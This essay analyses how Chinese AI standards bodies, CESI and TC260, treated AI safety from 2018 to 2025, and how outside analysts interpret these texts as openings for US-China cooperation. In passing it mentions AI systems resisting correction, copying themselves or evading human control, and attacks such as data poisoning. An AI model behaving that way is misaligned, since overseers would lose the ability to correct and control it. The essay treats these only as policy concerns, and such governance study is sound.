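The people who write China's AI standards knew about some of the more serious worries over AI by 2018, but they mostly treated them as matters of product safety and liability. CESI's white paper of that year has about a page on AI safety, and only a few of its sentences express anything like a fear of losing control of AI. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, wrote about loss of control and weapons far more directly in 2025. Analysts disagree over what such texts reveal about the intentions of China's leaders.

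### One page on safety

The safety passage, section 3.3.1, is five paragraphs long in DigiChina's excerpt. CESI first observes that AI systems can operate without human intervention and correct themselves. Once a system is running, it needs no further instructions, and its decisions "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity". This sounds like AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. But the next sentence says that designers and manufacturers may fail to predict the risks "inherent to a product", which is how an engineer might describe the risks of any machine.

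CESI comes closest to discussing alignment two paragraphs later, where it says that the design goals of AI must match the interests, ethics and morals of most humans, so that algorithms make "relatively safe decisions" even in different environments. Alignment researchers also worry about whether a system has the right goal and whether it will still behave well in situations its designers didn't test.

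However, CESI traces the outcome to the technology's "initial settings", as if a machine follows whatever goal its designer picks. Much alignment research studies how this can fail. A system may learn a goal nobody chose, or follow its instructions literally in a way nobody wanted. CESI mentions neither problem and doesn't consider that a system might resist correction.

CESI's paragraph on the spread of AI contrasts it with nuclear technology, which needs heavy infrastructure. CESI says that people with the right skills can build AI anywhere, and that outsiders can't easily track the programs or control how they spread. This is a worry about proliferation and misuse rather than alignment, because the danger comes from people making and sharing programs. The contrast with nuclear technology holds less well now for the most capable models, which need enormous data centres, but it still fits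 models that anyone can download.

Since traditional methods of control aren't available, CESI wants regulators to consider "deeper ethical issues" and make sure that AI meets ethical requirements. This remedy is a little odd, because CESI doesn't explain how the requirements would stop somebody who ignores them.

The rest of the passage covers ordinary legal and diplomatic matters. CESI wants clear rights and obligations for developers, manufacturers, service providers and users, so that it's possible to settle who is at fault. It also notes that countries have different rules, and says China should promote universal principles and standards for AI safety. The ethics section is arguably more forward-looking than this passage when it says, in a single sentence, that developers should attend to the hazards of several AI systems working together.

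CESI doesn't seem to have regarded these dangers as urgent. It ends its discussion of safety, ethics and privacy by asking policymakers to set aside "superficial press speculation" and advertising hype. The preface, which explains why the paper matters, mentions no danger from AI itself.

### "Threats to humans"

Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China relies on a different passage, section 4.5.7 of the white paper. Concordia quotes CESI as calling for regulation and assessment of AI systems that directly affect human safety and "may constitute threats to humans". Concordia reads this as suggesting "a broad threat perception".

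In the Chinese text, the passage is the seventh of eight items in a list of what AI standards need to cover. It opens with personal and biometric data, which AI systems may collect without proper privacy protection. The sentence that Concordia quotes comes next. CESI doesn't specify which systems it means, but two items earlier it gives driverless systems and service robots as examples of products to assess. The sentence could describe a faulty driverless car or a superhuman AI, so it isn't good evidence that CESI was thinking of either.

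Concordia's quotation also leaves out the most cautious part. CESI wants standards bodies and others to regulate and assess such systems before they come into wide use. This is a precautionary approach, though regulators do the same with medicines and aircraft.

"Broad" is a fair description if it means CESI had many kinds of harm in mind. The passage is much weaker evidence of concern about frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable systems, such as loss of human control or help with making weapons.

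The white paper's plans for safety standards support the narrower reading. CESI proposes some general research, including a reference architecture for AI safety, standards for ethical design and ways of testing algorithms. But its examples are about applications, such as data security in automated warehouses and the misuse of customer data in finance, and none is about a system pursuing the wrong goal.

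The word "controllable" can mislead in a similar way. CESI recommends that research on core technologies aim for AI that is 安全可控, usually translated as "secure and controllable". The phrase appears in a recommendation about overcoming technological bottlenecks, so CESI may have meant Chinese control over the technology at least as much as human control over AI, which is the meaning a safety researcher might assume.

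Concordia's overall judgement in 2023 was more careful than its reading of this sentence. It found that Chinese AI safety standards mostly covered security and robustness, and that China was not using its domestic governance tools against frontier risks, although it could later. The timing may help explain why Concordia looked hard for signs of concern. In a conversation published by Carnegie Council, its staff recalled that British policymakers were then debating whether to invite China to the first global AI safety summit. Concordia thought that the summit was a unique opportunity to bring the major powers together, and that foreign experts knew very little about Chinese work on safety.

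### The General Group's ethics papers

The first of the General Group's papers on ethics was the 2019 *Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Analysis Report*. The most useful English account of it is a paragraph in CSET's translation of TC260's white paper from the same year. According to TC260, the General Group published the report in April and proposed two ethical principles, responsibility and the fundamental interests of humans.

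These are the two principles of the 2018 white paper with slightly different wording, down to the pair of lesser principles under the second. Nothing in TC260's account concerns loss of control. (TC260 also credits the General Group with publishing the 2018 white paper, although CESI compiled it.)

There is faint evidence of newer thinking in 2023. Concordia says in the executive summary of its report that "China's top AI standards body" referred to alignment in a document that year, and takes this as a sign of growing attention to frontier capabilities. Concordia names neither the body nor the document in the summary. The description could fit either the General Group's 2023 guidelines on ethics governance or a white paper that TC260 published in May 2023. In either case, a reference to alignment would show only that the drafters knew of the idea.

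### What TC260 wrote

TC260 is a separate body, so its papers can't establish what the General Group thinks. But the two are connected through CESI, which houses the General Group's secretariat and is the first institutional author listed in TC260's 2019 white paper.

Concordia reads that paper, too, as a sign of concern about advanced AI. According to Concordia, TC260 worried that "emergence" could make algorithms harder to understand and that "autonomy" could lead to "self-improvement". To a safety researcher, "self-improvement" suggests an AI that redesigns itself and becomes steadily more capable.

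The passage is milder in CSET's translation. It comes from a discussion of black boxes, systems whose reasoning people can't follow. TC260 uses "emergence" to mean complex behaviour that arises from simple rules, and limits its remarks on autonomy to "today's weak AI". It says that deep learning algorithms can "learn and evolve" from unlabelled data without programmers stepping in, which describes ordinary machine learning. "Self-improvement" and "evolve" may translate the same Chinese phrase, but the context supports the milder reading.

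Better evidence of concern appears, unexpectedly, under infrastructure. TC260 warns that AI systems may meet situations their designers never considered, because complex environments have too many possible states to test. It adds that a system that continues to learn after deployment may be hard to predict. Both are recognisable alignment problems, but TC260 gives each only a sentence or two and spends far more space on attacks, such as altering a road sign so that a driverless car misreads it, or corrupting the data used to train a model.

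The drafters had also read some of the Western literature. They summarise the Asilomar AI principles, which came out of a 2017 conference on beneficial AI. Their summary covers all 13 principles on ethics and values, including value alignment, human control and avoiding an arms race, but leaves out the separate group on longer-term issues, which includes catastrophic risk and AI that recursively improves itself. The drafters therefore had access to these ideas in 2019 but omitted them, at least from this summary.

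Generative AI did not immediately change TC260's priorities. The next edition of its white paper, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), says in its introduction that the technology has brought many new risks. It first names risks to "online ideological security" (网络意识形态安全), then to data security and personal information security.

The change is much clearer in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, guided the work. In their Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that the framework covers nearly thirty risks and goes deeper into catastrophic ones than the first version did a year earlier.

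One of its warnings is about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern is that extremists could use AI to obtain dangerous knowledge, not that an AI could escape human control, as the wording might suggest. The proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of training data.

The framework deals with control of AI systems separately. TC260 says in an appendix that humans should retain final authority over decisions, and it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Seven years earlier, in 2018, CESI had observed that traditional means of control were lacking and turned to ethics.

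Some of the countermeasures are less concrete. TC260 warns that open-source models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, a more specific version of CESI's worry about spread. But Sheehan and Singer find the response unsatisfying, because TC260 only calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws pass from one model to another.

### Plans and finished standards

The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect it to influence standards because the first version quickly did. Four months after releasing that version, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Including intelligence allows for the possibility that a more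 capable system is more dangerous even when used for the same purpose.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter covering January to March of that year, likewise listed "frontier risks in technical standards plans" among the main developments. But the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention are about labelling AI-generated content, which is a present-day problem. They say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this to change.

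A frontier risk can also disappear between drafts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 TC260's safety requirements for generative AI mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but that TC260 removed the reference from a later draft. The paper gives no reason for the removal. TC260 may have thought the subject belonged elsewhere, and the subject reappeared a year later in Framework 2.0. Still, anyone who cites a draft as evidence of Chinese concern should check what remains in the final text.

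### Are these texts openings for cooperation?

Siddiqui and colleagues make the most systematic case that they are. Jeffrey Ding, who translated the 2018 excerpts, is a co-author. The team collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked each passage that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from CSET's AGORA database. Two authors then independently rated the overlap between the two countries' views as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

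They found at least moderate overlap on seven of the eight risks they tracked.

| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The two strong matches concern ordinary product quality. "Dangerous capabilities" is the category closest to frontier AI risk, but there is less agreement there than the label suggests. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI systems copying themselves or evading human control, but say that Americans discuss these problems much more widely. They also describe a safety test by CAICT, a state-linked think tank, that includes hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents instead cover how much an AI system would help somebody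 build a weapon.

Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their study because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This partly answers the suspicion that Chinese talk of AI safety is meant only for foreigners. But 115 of the 241 Chinese passages come from companies and only 82 from the government or the Party, while 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch. So the study largely compares Chinese companies with the US government, and much of the American material comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded.

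They included companies because companies help write standards and influence policy in both countries. They also used Concordia's 2023 report as one of two sources for finding government documents, which could have biased the sample towards texts that discuss safety.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion by quoting Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists, and cites no standards papers. MIRI is an American organisation that has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The memo's most important quotation is from Xi Jinping, who in July 2026 called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to always remain under human control. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations had spoken of keeping the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments".

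These statements, including Xi's speech, are not open to one objection to relying on standards papers, which is that experts and companies write them and leaders need not follow them. Of the 29 institutions that wrote TC260's 2019 white paper, 21 are companies, among them IBM's Chinese subsidiary.

But most of the official statements MIRI quotes come from international settings, such as the UN, Davos and a global AI conference in Shanghai, where governments have diplomatic reasons to sound cooperative. Several of its most alarming quotations are from scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, has warned of human extinction. His warning is evidence of a prominent researcher's views, not of government policy.

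Framework 2.0 is harder to discount in this way. TC260 published it in both English and Chinese, and describes the first version as a way to carry out China's international AI initiative. However, Sheehan and Singer point out that officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and that the first version led to Chinese standards. They conclude that it is mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it more likely to reflect what its drafters think. They also judge that China currently gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its actions.

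Borrowed language is another reason for caution. When TC260 summarises the Asilomar principles, or takes definitions of AI misuse from a draft international standard, it shows familiarity with foreign ideas but not necessarily agreement with them. Shared terms do make technical talks easier. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggests seeking out the individuals who have worked directly on AI safety standards, because TC260 covers so many technologies. That advice depends only on who drafted the documents, so it holds even if they say little about Chinese leaders.

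Siddiqui and colleagues note that common ground on a subject doesn't necessarily make it the most valuable one to discuss. They suggest that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups. They recommend that talks on technical standards, at ISO or elsewhere, leave out national security and concentrate on the safety of commercial products.
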